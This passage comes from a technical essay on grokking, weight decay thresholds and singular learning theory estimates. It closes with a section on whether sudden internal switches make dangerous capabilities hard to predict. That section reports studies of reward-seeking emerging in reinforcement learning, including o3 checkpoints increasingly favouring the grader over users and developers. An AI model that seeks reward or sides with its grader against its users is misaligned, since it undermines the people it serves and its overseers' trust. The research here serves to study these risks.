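| 10,000 | 0.0097 | 0.000015 |
| 100,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0000015 |

With 100 examples, solution 2 is favoured at every β because its lower λ outweighs its larger error. With 1,000 examples, the boundary lies 0.0023 below its final value, a shift about 16 times the width of the switch. This should be easy to see in networks that actually sample the posterior.

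The formula also allows a switch between two solutions that fit the training data equally well. With E₁ = E₂, the boundary is at

β*(n) = (λ₂ − λ₁) × (log n) / [n × (N₁ − N₂)]

The boundary is positive if the solution with the larger weights has the smaller λ. That solution is more probable below the boundary, because it has a greater volume of good settings, and less probable above it, because of the penalty on its weights. Unlike an ordinary crossing, this boundary moves steadily towards zero as the amount of data grows.

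### How the penalty changes λ

We cannot simply insert the values of λ for the unpenalized loss, because the penalty removes some of the freedom that λ measures. For example, if we penalize all 18 parameters, including the biases, the pentagon's sixth bias is no longer free to take any negative value, because the penalty pulls it up towards zero. Once it reaches zero, raising it a little further reduces the error, so it continues to just below 1/12, which turns the pentagon into its variant with a positive bias.

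That variant has the same λ as the hexagon, so the (log n)/n correction is zero. With halved losses, the two solutions cross at β ≈ 0.0012 for every n, if we ignore the constants and the penalty's small effects on the other weights. For the plain pentagon, whose λ is 7, the formula would give a boundary of 0.0016 at n = 10,000 and no positive boundary for n below about 1,010.

The same thing happens in other networks. An L2 penalty curves upward in every direction, so it fixes any weight that the error doesn't determine. The only remaining free motions are those that don't change the sum of squares, such as rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer in a linear network. Two competing solutions with the same number of such motions have the same λ. For example, in a linear network with three single weights in a row, the learned solution and the zero solution both have a λ of 1.5.

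Free directions remain an advantage, but a smaller one. Take a direction in which only the penalty restrains the weight. Compared with a direction in which the error has a curvature h, it lowers the free energy by

½ × log(h / 2β)

For h = 0.2 and β = 0.001, this is 2.3. It doesn't grow with n, so it shifts the boundary by an amount proportional to 1/n rather than (log n)/n. This assumes that nβ is well above 1. When β is around 1/n or smaller, the penalty is about as weak as a fixed prior, so it is better to use λ for the unpenalized loss.

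So in a typical sweep of β with plenty of data, λ probably has little effect on where a switch occurs. It matters more when there are few examples, when the penalty is very weak, or when one solution has many more norm-preserving symmetries than the other.

### Gradient descent does not sample the posterior

The formula describes how probable each solution is in a posterior, but training follows a single path through the weights and may never reach the most probable solution. In *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Carroll distinguishes the theory's proven core theorems from their implications for modern deep learning, which he calls "still speculative".

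Even a method designed to sample the posterior can fail to do so. With 4,000 examples, most of Chen and colleagues' random walks began near the pentagon with a positive bias and rarely left it, although the hexagon was better. The measured share of hexagons therefore depended mainly on where the walks started. In theory, more data make the posterior's switch between solutions sharper, but they also make the barriers between solutions harder to cross, so an actual run is more likely to miss the switch.

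Chen and colleagues therefore propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. When training moves from one solution to another, they expect the posterior to switch between the same two solutions at some number of examples. The posterior can also switch without a matching move in training, as with the pentagon and hexagon.

They tested the hypothesis on the same small network with 1,000 examples, starting from noisy square arrangements chosen to encourage transitions. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched solutions they had already classified, then fell suddenly to another such plateau. Each time it fell, the estimated λ rose, just as the posterior moves towards solutions with higher λ as data increase. For most transitions, the free-energy curves of the two solutions also crossed. Two transitions were inconclusive because the curves crossed at so few examples that the result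 depended on the constants. This is reasonable support for the hypothesis in one tiny network.

Grokking is harder to reconcile with the idea that a jump during training has a switch in the posterior as its antecedent. If a network moves from memorizing to generalizing while its training loss stays near zero and λ falls, the new solution is at least as good on both terms of the formula. The posterior should then give it more weight at every n, so there is no switch to act as the antecedent. A memorizing solution has to store more as the training set grows, so its λ may rise with n. This might resolve the conflict, but the formula treats λ as fixed and doesn't cover that case.

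Noise in training offers a more direct link between training and the posterior. As Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, gradient descent with random batches and a constant learning rate often behaves approximately like sampling from a posterior at some temperature T. Dividing the loss by T in the free energy changes the correction in β*(n) to

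T × (λ₁ − λ₂) × log(n/T) / n

The correction disappears when there is no noise, so only the total losses matter, but as noise increases, the boundary should move in favour of the solution with the smaller λ. Researchers could test this by repeating a sweep of β with several batch sizes. They would need to avoid AdamW and start runs from both solutions, in case one is metastable.

### How reliable estimates of λ are

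Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large nonlinear network, so researchers estimate it. Furman and Lau evaluated a method that starts from the trained weights and takes a random walk around them, with a pull back towards the start. The walk is noisier than one that samples the posterior, because it uses a temperature of log n. The estimate of λ is the average rise in n × loss during the walk, divided by log n. (Their printed formula multiplies by log n, but a single weight with loss w² gives the correct value of ½ only if one divides.)

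To save time, the walk computes each step from a random batch of examples, which removes the mathematical guarantee that the estimate is unbiased. In a small ReLU network, the estimate still agreed closely with that of a slower method that uses all the examples. It also matched the known theoretical values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These tests don't establish its accuracy for large nonlinear networks.

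Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, found that estimates of λ were too low for polynomials with up to about 1,000 coefficients. λ should be about half the number of coefficients, but the estimates fell below that, and more so when the inputs covered a narrower range. Lakkapragada suggests that different polynomials can be identical on a limited range of inputs. That can't be the reason, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients. A more likely cause is that high powers of small numbers are almost zero. If no input exceeds 0.5, the coefficient of x¹⁰⁰ has practically no effect on the loss, so it looks like a free direction in a random walk of ordinary length.

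The estimate of λ also depends on the sampler's settings. Chen and colleagues sometimes got negative estimates for solutions with a lot of freedom. The true λ can't be negative, but the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. Cullen and colleagues use the same sampler settings in all their runs and rely on comparisons rather than absolute values. In a sweep of β, a jump in the estimate is therefore more trustworthy if it persists when the researcher changes the length and step size of the sampler's walk.

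### λ during grokking

Cullen and colleagues estimated λ throughout training on addition modulo 53. Their networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons that square their inputs. They trained the networks on 40 percent of the questions, using 100 random seeds. The networks soon fitted the training data. The estimated λ then rose to a peak and fell as accuracy on unseen questions climbed, even though it was estimated from training data alone. After accuracy had levelled off, λ kept falling while the average curvature of the loss began to rise, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

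They interpret this as a move from a memorizing solution with a high λ to a generalizing one with a low λ, but their exact formulas don't clearly support that ordering. For a network of this size, they give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing solution, and 80,896 for a generalizing solution that makes full use of its 1,024 neurons. The generalizing λ falls below the upper end of the memorizing range only if the network effectively uses fewer than about 344 distinct neurons. They warn that 80,896 is a reference value and that a trained network may have a lower λ.

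The two formulas also count different things, because the one for the memorizing solution treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out any freedom or complexity in its weights. With only about 1,120 training examples for roughly 163,000 parameters, it is doubtful that a formula for large n applies at all. The measured rise and fall is therefore better evidence of an internal change than the theoretical comparison is.

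Lakkapragada tested whether free energy could predict when grokking happens. Of 500 networks trained on the same arithmetic task, 168 grokked. The time each took was weakly related to the change in free energy, in the predicted direction. A similar test on the toy model of superposition was inconclusive, because the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. These results are perhaps unsurprising, since escape times depend on the height of the barrier, which the difference in free energy between the starting and final states doesn't determine.

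Cullen and colleagues also repeated their training runs at several strengths of weight decay and found a similar relationship between λ and generalization. They plotted λ against training time, so their results don't show whether λ jumps between fully trained networks as β increases. Testing that would require training networks fully at closely spaced values of β. Estimating λ for each network both with and without the penalty in the loss would help, because a weight that only the penalty holds in place counts towards λ in the first estimate but not in the second.

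## Grokking at different strengths of weight decay

Networks trained on modular addition usually memorize when weight decay is very weak and grok when it is stronger. Researchers who vary the weight decay strength β find the boundary well above zero. If the boundary were a crossing between two solutions that fit the training data equally well, it would be close to zero. So either the two solutions compete in a more complicated way, or the networks below the boundary have not finished training.

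### A circuit that grows before accuracy does

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies their finished network used, they could measure how much copies saved during training relied on them. Restricted loss is the network's error when only those five frequencies remain in its logits, and it falls as the general circuit gets stronger. Excluded loss is the error on training questions after the researchers remove only those five frequencies. It is low if the network relies on memorized answers and high if it calculates them. The table shows the results at β = 1.

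| Epochs | Stage | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | Falls | Stays high | Low |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | Low |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Rises to nearly 100 percent |

The general circuit had therefore been growing for about 8,000 epochs before accuracy on new questions rose. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in these runs is also one training step. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup, when the network lost its memorized answers. In four other runs with different random starts, memorization also ended at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later stages varied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, describes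 grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

Without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, so the general circuit did not seem to form at all. With weight decay, a larger β sped up grokking. (The paper's appendix gives about 3,000 epochs at β = 0.3 and 20,000 at β = 3, which contradicts its own text and figure captions. The two numbers are probably swapped.)

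### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain this as a competition between two circuits. The usual training loss for classification keeps falling as the right answer's logit grows, even after every answer is correct, so training pushes logits up while weight decay pushes weights down. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. When the two pressures balance, the more efficient circuit should be the stronger one.

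Grokking then requires that the network can form both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, that the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and that it is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one of which also held the right answers to new questions. Training could only adjust how strongly each table contributed. When they made the two tables equally quick to learn, the delay before generalization disappeared, and when they made the generalizing table less efficient, the network never generalized.

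The efficiency argument implies no threshold in β, because a general circuit that gives the same logits on every training question with smaller weights is better whether β is 10 or 0.00001.

A mixture of the two doesn't change this. In the simulation, let w_G and w_M be the strengths of the general and memorizing tables, and P_G and P_M the weight norms they need at strength 1. Both tables give the same answers on training questions, so the error depends only on w_G + w_M. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is

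β × (P_G² × w_G^(2/n) + P_M² × w_M^(2/n))

where n plays the part of the number of layers. Because β multiplies the whole expression, it cannot affect the cheapest way to divide a given total between the two tables. It affects only how large the total should be. If n is below 2, the best network is a mixture. For n = 1.5 and a memorizing table that needs 10 percent more norm, the general table should be about 1.8 times as strong. If n is above 2, the penalty has the same cusp as in deep linear networks, and the more efficient table takes over completely. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes are possible.

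This argument assumes that the same mechanism is more efficient at every logit size, which may not be true. If memorizing were more efficient for large logits and calculating more efficient for small ones, β could determine which mechanism the network learns, because β sets the size of the logits. Varma and colleagues found that memorizing circuits varied much more in norm than generalizing ones and could be more efficient at the extremes.

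### A critical amount of data

On this account, the number of training examples determines whether the network memorizes or generalizes. A memorizing network needs more weight for each additional example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorizing takes less weight than generalizing. This size should not depend on β, as long as β is above zero.

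Varma and colleagues measured the norm that memorization and the general calculation each need to produce a given logit. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize, and others on so much data that the general calculation produced more than 95 percent of the size of their logits. The norm needed rose with the amount of data for the networks trained on random labels and stayed constant for the others.

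Varma and colleagues then took networks that had learned addition modulo 113 from all 12,769 questions and continued training them on only some of those questions. Networks that kept enough questions continued to generalize, but those that kept too few went back to memorizing. Their accuracy on the removed questions fell almost to zero while their training accuracy stayed at 100 percent, which the researchers call ungrokking. The curves of final accuracy against dataset size were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, both on this task and on most of the other arithmetic and symmetry tasks they tried. This is the best direct evidence that β does not determine which circuit the network uses, at least over the range they tested.

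The change with dataset size was sharp in accuracy but gradual inside the network. In networks that held a mixture of both circuits, the ratio of the general circuit's logit to the memorizing circuit's rose steadily with the amount of data, over six orders of magnitude. Accuracy changes only over the narrow range where the two are about equal. (The measures of circuit strength are rough, and Varma and colleagues warn that they tend to overstate the general circuit.)

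The critical size also depended on a network's history. Networks that had already generalized dropped to about 70 percent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 questions, while a network trained from scratch reached that level with about 2,000. This resembles hysteresis, but the network trained from scratch may just have needed more time. One run with 1,532 questions, 12 percent of the total, reached 55 percent accuracy at around epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs and then rose to 100 percent. Nanda and colleagues, using almost the same network and settings, saw no grokking with 10 or 20 percent of the questions, but they stopped training after 40,000 epochs.

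### Verma's sweep

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* varies β directly. Verma trained four-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer on half of the 9,409 possible addition problems modulo 97, using AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001. In the main sweep, the estimated boundary between memorizing and grokking was β = 0.0158 (95 percent interval 0.0109 to 0.0200), and the networks collapsed at β = 10.

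The boundary also depends on the type of network. Every network in the next table trained for 10,000 epochs. The transformer rows combine four arithmetic operations, and the other rows cover only addition. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. Mamba is a newer type that also reads this way and does not use attention.

| Network | Parameters | β at which half the networks grok | 95% interval | Networks that grokked |
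|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.82 million | 0.0077 | 0.0056–0.0106 | 102 of 140 |
| Medium transformer | 19 million | 0.0128 | 0.0076–0.0194 | 82 of 140 |
| Mamba | 0.96 million | 0.0144 | 0.0106–0.0159 | 46 of 70 |
| LSTM | 7.68 million | 0.0365 | 0.0299–0.0473 | 22 of 70 |
| Fully connected | Not matched | 0.0511 | 0.0495–0.0591 | 13 of 70 |

Verma tracked the transformers' internal state with two order parameters that require little enough computation to measure during training. One is the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of different heads. The other is how much the heads vary in how widely they distribute their attention. At β = 1, the heads became more alike around the time of grokking, as the similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995, and later specialized, as it fell to 0.88 while accuracy stayed high.

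These measures probably don't track the circuit that does the addition. When Verma reset two of the eight heads at the point of greatest spread, the heads specialized less afterwards, but every network still grokked at about the same time. The published curves also plot attention over training time, so they don't show whether attention changes abruptly as β crosses 0.0158.

### Does the boundary mark the end of training?

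Verma includes a simple model in which the favored solution, whether memorizing, general or collapsed, is the one with the lowest sum of error and β times complexity. If the memorizing and general solutions fit the training data equally well, their sums cross at β = 0. The collapsed solution fits the data much worse, so the boundary between generalizing and collapse must lie at a positive β. A model of this kind can explain why networks collapse at β = 10, but not a lower boundary at 0.0158.

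A delay that grows as β falls could explain it, as in the theory of Pracher and colleagues. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves the late stage of training exactly for linear models and finds that when weight decay is weak, the delay is proportional to

(1 − momentum) / (learning rate × β)

Momentum is the fraction of each step that the optimizer carries over into the next, so raising it from 0 to 0.9 makes grokking ten times faster. Kim found that the delay in modular addition followed the same formula. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) likewise separates a fast process that fits the training data from a slow one that reorganizes the network's representation. If training stops after the fast process but before the slow one finishes, the training error is small but accuracy on new questions can still be low.

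The clearest data on weak decay come from Xu (2026), *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*. Xu trained small two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 together, and in a second series added a sum of squares as a third task. Xu allowed more training steps at weaker decay, from 30,000 at β = 1 to 250,000 at β = 0.1. The table gives the number of steps before addition generalized, averaged over three random seeds.

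| β | Two tasks: steps | Two tasks: β × steps | Three tasks: steps | Three tasks: β × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13,300 | 21,100 | 21,100 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 8,100 | 26,300 | 13,100 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 8,500 | 54,500 | 16,300 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 9,000 | 82,200 | 16,400 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 9,800 | 179,900 | 18,000 |
| 0 | Never | – | Never | – |

Below β = 0.5, the product of β and the delay is nearly constant, so halving β roughly doubles the delay. Xu nevertheless divides these results into a fast and a slow regime, with a critical value near β = 0.3. If every two-task network had stopped training after 30,000 steps, those at β = 0.2 and 0.1 would have counted as failures, and the apparent threshold would have been near 0.3. If they had all trained for 250,000 steps, it would have been near 0.04.

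Such a threshold can be very sharp. The three two-task runs at β = 0.1 differed in duration by only about 3 percent, so almost all networks on one side of the cutoff would finish and almost none on the other side would. The steep rise in Verma's success rate therefore does not count against this explanation.

Verma's times to grok can be extrapolated in the same way. Raising β 20-fold, from 0.1 to 2, cut the time 13-fold, from 1,090 epochs to 83, so the time was roughly proportional to β^(−0.86). The next table shows where the boundary should appear if the time continues to follow that rule at lower β, or if it grows in proportion to 1/β.

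| Training budget (epochs) | Boundary if delay ∝ β^(−0.86) | Boundary if delay ∝ 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.0076 | 0.011 |
| 20,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0055 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 |

Verma measured a boundary of 0.0077 for small transformers trained for 10,000 epochs, which agrees well with the middle column. The main sweep's value of 0.0158 would fit training for about 5,000 epochs, but not for 20,000.

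Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold at 0.0158. In the experiment on attention heads, all ten untouched networks at β = 0.015 grokked, although the fitted curve implies that slightly fewer than half should. In the 10,000-epoch runs with four operations, 7 of 40 networks grokked at β = 0.003, about a fifth of that threshold. Verma attributes the different estimates to differences in protocol, which is reasonable but implies that the threshold depends on the protocol as well as the networks.

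An appendix to the paper goes further and derives the boundary from the length of training. If weight decay shrinks the weight norm exponentially towards its final value, the smallest β that completes a fraction q of the fall within T epochs is

β = −ln(1 − q) / (η × c × T)

where η is the learning rate and c is a constant fitted to the norm's actual decline. With q = 0.99, η = 0.001, c = 18.6 and T = 20,000, this gives 0.0124, which is inside the measured interval. The number itself means little. Setting q to 0.9 halves it, and c ranged from 8.1 to 19.2 across five random seeds. Verma calls the result a consistency check rather than a derivation from first principles. But the formula has T in the denominator, so it predicts that a longer sweep would find a lower boundary.

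If this explanation is right, a sweep of β with a fixed number of steps mostly shows networks at different points along the same path. We can estimate those points from the stages that Nanda and colleagues measured at β = 1, assuming that everything after memorization takes time proportional to 1/β. If training always stopped at epoch 14,000, a network with β = 0.3 would be about halfway through forming its general circuit. At β = 0.63, the circuit would be complete but accuracy on new questions would still be low, and all of the rise in accuracy would occur between β = 0.63 and β = 1. The circuit would change gradually across the sweep, even though accuracy seemed to change abruptly.

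### Holding the weight norm fixed

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the effect of large weights directly. They trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on modular addition. As the networks memorized, their total weight norm rose quickly, and then weight decay slowly reduced it. With 59 as the divisor and β = 1, the networks grokked when the norm fell to about 55, whether trained on 30 or 65 percent of the questions.

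That looks like a norm the network must reach before it can generalize. To find out, Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights after every step so that the norm stayed at a chosen value. The networks grokked at every norm they tried for this divisor, but higher norms took much longer. At 85 percent of the usual norm, the typical network needed 1,492 steps. It needed 4,077 at the usual norm, 13,426 at 115 percent and 27,925 at 130 percent. Over most of that range, the time to grok was proportional to

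e^(7.5 × held norm / usual norm)

so a norm 10 percent higher roughly doubled the delay. The same exponent fitted four different divisors. A transformer without normalization followed a law of the same form with an exponent of about 15, for which 10 percent more norm means a delay nearly five times as long.

The experiment also showed that a limit on training time can be mistaken for a threshold. At 130 percent of the usual norm and the lowest learning rate, no network grokked in the first 20,000 steps, and the team had concluded in an earlier report that a high norm prevents grokking. With 30,000 steps, 12 to 16 of the 16 networks at each learning rate grokked. Truong and colleagues found no norm at which the delay became infinite, though they don't rule one out beyond the range they tested.

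The law concerns the norm, so it applies to β only indirectly. Weaker decay lowers the norm more slowly and leaves it larger when the network groks. The norm at grokking was about 49 at β = 3, 55 at β = 1 and 63 at β = 0.3. Truong and colleagues say that no strength of weight decay reaches the slow states they created by rescaling, which had norms of 63 to 71. But they based this on runs with β between 1 and 8, and the norm they report at β = 0.3 is already at the bottom of the 63 to 71 range.

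The law can't be used to calculate a boundary for Verma's or Xu's transformers, which rescale their internal values to a standard size at every layer, so the size of most weights doesn't affect the output. In such a transformer, Truong and colleagues found that holding one group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. The exponential delay also did not fully carry over to a task in which the network had to find a few relevant bits among many.

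### What longer runs would show

Repeating Verma's sweep with much longer training would test the explanation directly. If the delay grows smoothly as β falls, the boundary should move to a lower β each time the training budget increases, and a small transformer at β = 0.001 should grok after between 57,000 and 109,000 epochs. If 0.0158 is a real threshold, networks at β = 0.001 would still be memorizing after a million epochs.

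A third possibility is that the weakly regularized networks are stuck in a metastable memorizing solution and escape only by chance. Their escape times would then vary widely between seeds, because the standard deviation of a random waiting time is about as large as its average. Xu's two-task networks varied far less, which suggests steady progress, at least down to β = 0.1. The three-task runs at that β varied more, with addition taking from 149,200 to 227,500 steps.

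A quicker test would be to train networks at β = 0.1 until they grok, then lower β to 0.005 and continue training. If memorizing is the better solution at 0.005, accuracy on new questions should eventually fall, as it does in ungrokking. If accuracy holds, the general circuit is at least locally stable at 0.005, and fresh networks fail to find it because of either too little training or their starting point. Measuring the strength of the general circuit in the fresh networks would help to tell which, since a circuit that is still growing when training stops would suggest too little training.

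Nanda and colleagues left open a small case that could be settled in the same way. With 53 as the divisor and 30 percent of the questions used for training, their networks did not generalize within 40,000 epochs at β = 1 but did at β = 5. They suggest that memorizing so few answers incurs little weight-decay penalty, so stronger decay is needed to favour the general circuit. The efficiency argument implies that β can't change which circuit has the lower penalty, and that the networks at β = 1 needed up to five times as long to generalize. Training them for 200,000 epochs would help decide between the two explanations.

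### What the time-limit explanation leaves out

Some networks grok with no weight decay at all, as in the best-known run of Power and colleagues, which took about a million steps. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their theory. They suspect that training itself also favours small weights, adding to the effect of weight decay. In the simplest version, this extra effect acts like a small additional decay β₀, and the delay is proportional to 1/(β + β₀). The delay would then be long but finite at β = 0, so with unlimited training time, grokking would have no lower boundary in β. Xu's networks show no sign of such an effect down to β = 0.1. If β₀ were close to 0.1, the product of β and the delay would shrink as β fell toward 0.1, but it grows slightly instead. β₀ could still be much smaller, which would fit the fact that those networks did not generalize without decay in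 runs of up to 250,000 steps.

Truong and colleagues review studies in which networks grok while their weight norm rises. These cases are harder to reconcile with the efficiency argument, because a preference for small weights can't be the cause of the grokking.

Networks can also lose the ability to generalize. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four values of β. All five kept their accuracy at β = 0.1, four at β = 0.5, three at β = 1 and four at β = 2. In the run that Verma examined most closely, accuracy on held-out questions fell to 46 percent. The efficiency argument doesn't explain why a network would abandon the more efficient circuit while its training data stay the same. In a longer sweep, some networks that fail at the end of training could have grokked earlier, so it is important to record when each network first generalizes.

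The optimizer complicates all of these comparisons. The efficiency argument concerns a penalty on the sum of squared weights (an L2 penalty), but Varma and colleagues, Verma and Xu all used AdamW, whose weight decay acts more like a cap on each weight. A circuit with a small sum of squares but a few very large weights would do well under an L2 penalty and badly under a cap. Kim's theory also predicts different behaviour for an L2 penalty and for AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step. The form of regularization can also affect whether grokking happens at all. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, no network grokked at any of the three strengths they tried. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, produced grokking at two of three rates.

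Verma kept the learning rate and batch size fixed throughout. If the boundary comes from limited training time, it should appear at a fixed value of the product of β, the learning rate and the number of steps. Doubling the learning rate would then halve the β at which the boundary appears, unless the larger steps make training unstable.

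## What sudden changes would mean for predicting dangerous capabilities

Mistaking a time limit for a threshold does little harm when the network only does modular addition. The mistake matters more when a company is about to train a larger language model and wants to predict whether it will be able to break into computer systems or help someone build a weapon. Companies test their existing models for such capabilities, but those tests may be a poor guide to the next model if a small change in training can switch a model to a different internal mechanism.

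The argument has four premises, and the conclusion needs all of them:

1. A network's internal mechanism can switch while a training setting varies smoothly.
2. Such switches happen along the axes that developers actually move, which are model size, data and reinforcement learning, and not only along β.
3. The switch shows up as a jump in a capability and does not disappear in an average.
4. Nothing that developers can measure beforehand gives warning.

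Results on the solvable networks prove a limited version of premise 1. In a linear network with three weight matrices, the best solution jumps as β changes, and the digit classifier of Ersoy and colleagues lost digits in steps. In both cases a whole ability disappears at once. That is enough for the argument if a dangerous capability can appear just as suddenly. A switch between two algorithms that work equally well, such as the Clock and the Pizza, would matter less, because it would give the model no new ability.

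### Larger models and more data

Theory gives some support for sudden change as the amount of training data grows. In the attention layer that Lavie and colleagues solved, the best solution jumped to copying at about 300 training sequences. The usual evidence for sudden change with model size is emergent abilities, which are skills at which small language models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Wei and colleagues documented about 100 of them in 2022, according to *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*. But *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the curves showing these abilities plot a single training run at each size.

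Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds at each size. The networks learned addition from examples of up to length 35 and were tested at length 40. One-layer networks of every width failed the test, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. With more layers, a group of successful networks appeared at three layers, clearly separate from the failures. Depth comes in whole layers, so this result doesn't show an abrupt change as a setting varies smoothly. Three layers may be enough to carry out a method that fewer layers cannot.

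Their other experiment varied the mixture of training data, which can change smoothly. They reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, to new random weights. They then continued training the model on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

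| Share of MMLU in the data | Accuracy of the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly all close to 0 |
| 10% | One cluster near 0, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or more |

Guessing among four options gives 25 percent accuracy, so the models scoring near zero were failing to produce a valid answer at all. The ability that appeared suddenly was mostly that of answering in the required format. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is about three times as large, learned to do this every time with 10 percent of MMLU in the data.

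These results show that size and data can both move a model from one group to another. They are weaker evidence of a switch in mechanism, because Zhao and colleagues measured the models' answers and losses, not their circuits.

### Reinforcement learning

After the initial training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and makes those outputs more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the resulting changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

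change in the average trait = covariance between the trait and each output's growth factor

The growth factor is an output's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose 20 percent of outputs have some trait, and one training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and the probability of all other outputs by 0.95. The covariance between the trait and the growth factor is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.2 − 0.95) = 0.04, and the trait's share rises by the same amount, from 20 to 24 percent.

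The paper applies this to a toy model in which the reward depends only on an action's quality. A trait that the reward ignored became more common if it was positively correlated with quality, and less common if the correlation was negative. A trait that no output displayed could not change in frequency. An unwanted trait can therefore spread without anyone rewarding it, but only if some outputs already display it.

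The equation tracked the toy model's traits closely, which is unsurprising because it describes a single step exactly. Forecasting a trait many steps ahead also requires knowing how the covariance will change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures behind such changes. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

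A trait can also spread smoothly and still appear to jump. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics, and a small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model has two ways of answering a prompt, and one of them earns more reward. Under plain policy gradient, the simplest method of reinforcement learning, the better answer's share f grows at a rate proportional to f²(1 − f)². If f starts at 0.1 percent and training stops when it reaches 90 percent, the run divides up like this:

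| Share of the better answer | Part of the training run |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 88% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% |
| 10% to 90% | 3% |

A researcher who tested ten evenly spaced checkpoints (saved copies of the model) would find the better answer in at most 1.2 percent of outputs at the first nine and in 90 percent at the tenth. Nothing has switched, since the same formula holds throughout. The starting share matters a great deal, because a model that started at 1 percent would finish in about an eighth of the time. And the change is visible early to anyone who samples enough outputs. By the middle of the run, the share has doubled to 0.2 percent, so 10,000 outputs would contain about 20 examples instead of 10. (GRPO, the method in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which shortens the early wait without removing it.)

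The boundary between two training outcomes in reinforcement learning can be predictable. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. If reasoning about reward is rarer at the start, more diverse training can make up for it. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line. If real models had such a boundary, developers could measure it in small experiments and extend the line, but the toy model's result may not carry over to language models.

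The weights of real language models also change fairly predictably during training. Across 13 models and 10 training algorithms, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single direction in each weight matrix's update captured most of the gain in reasoning. This part of the update changed roughly linearly throughout training. Extrapolating the final update from an early stretch of training sped up training by as much as 2.5 times and kept more than 96 percent of the reasoning performance.

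This is evidence against frequent switches during reinforcement learning, but it does not rule them out. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so a steady change in the weights can still produce a sudden change in behaviour. An average score on reasoning problems could also miss a rare but dangerous behaviour in the remaining few percent.

Few studies have measured an unwanted trait directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another, then measured which behavior it chose. Later checkpoints leaned more toward the grader's preference, but four checkpoints are too few to distinguish a jump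 from a steady rise. The effect may also depend on the model or the training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

So the case for premise 2 is reasonable for data and model size but weak for reinforcement learning, where the best evidence so far suggests that change is gradual but can look sudden.

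### When the score makes the jump

Premise 3 links the mechanism to the capability, but that link can fail in two ways. A capability score can jump without an abrupt change inside the model, or the model can switch mechanisms while the score barely changes.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities seem to appear suddenly because of measures such as exact match, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right (recounted in Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*). Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

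| Accuracy per token (p) | Ten-token answers fully right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |
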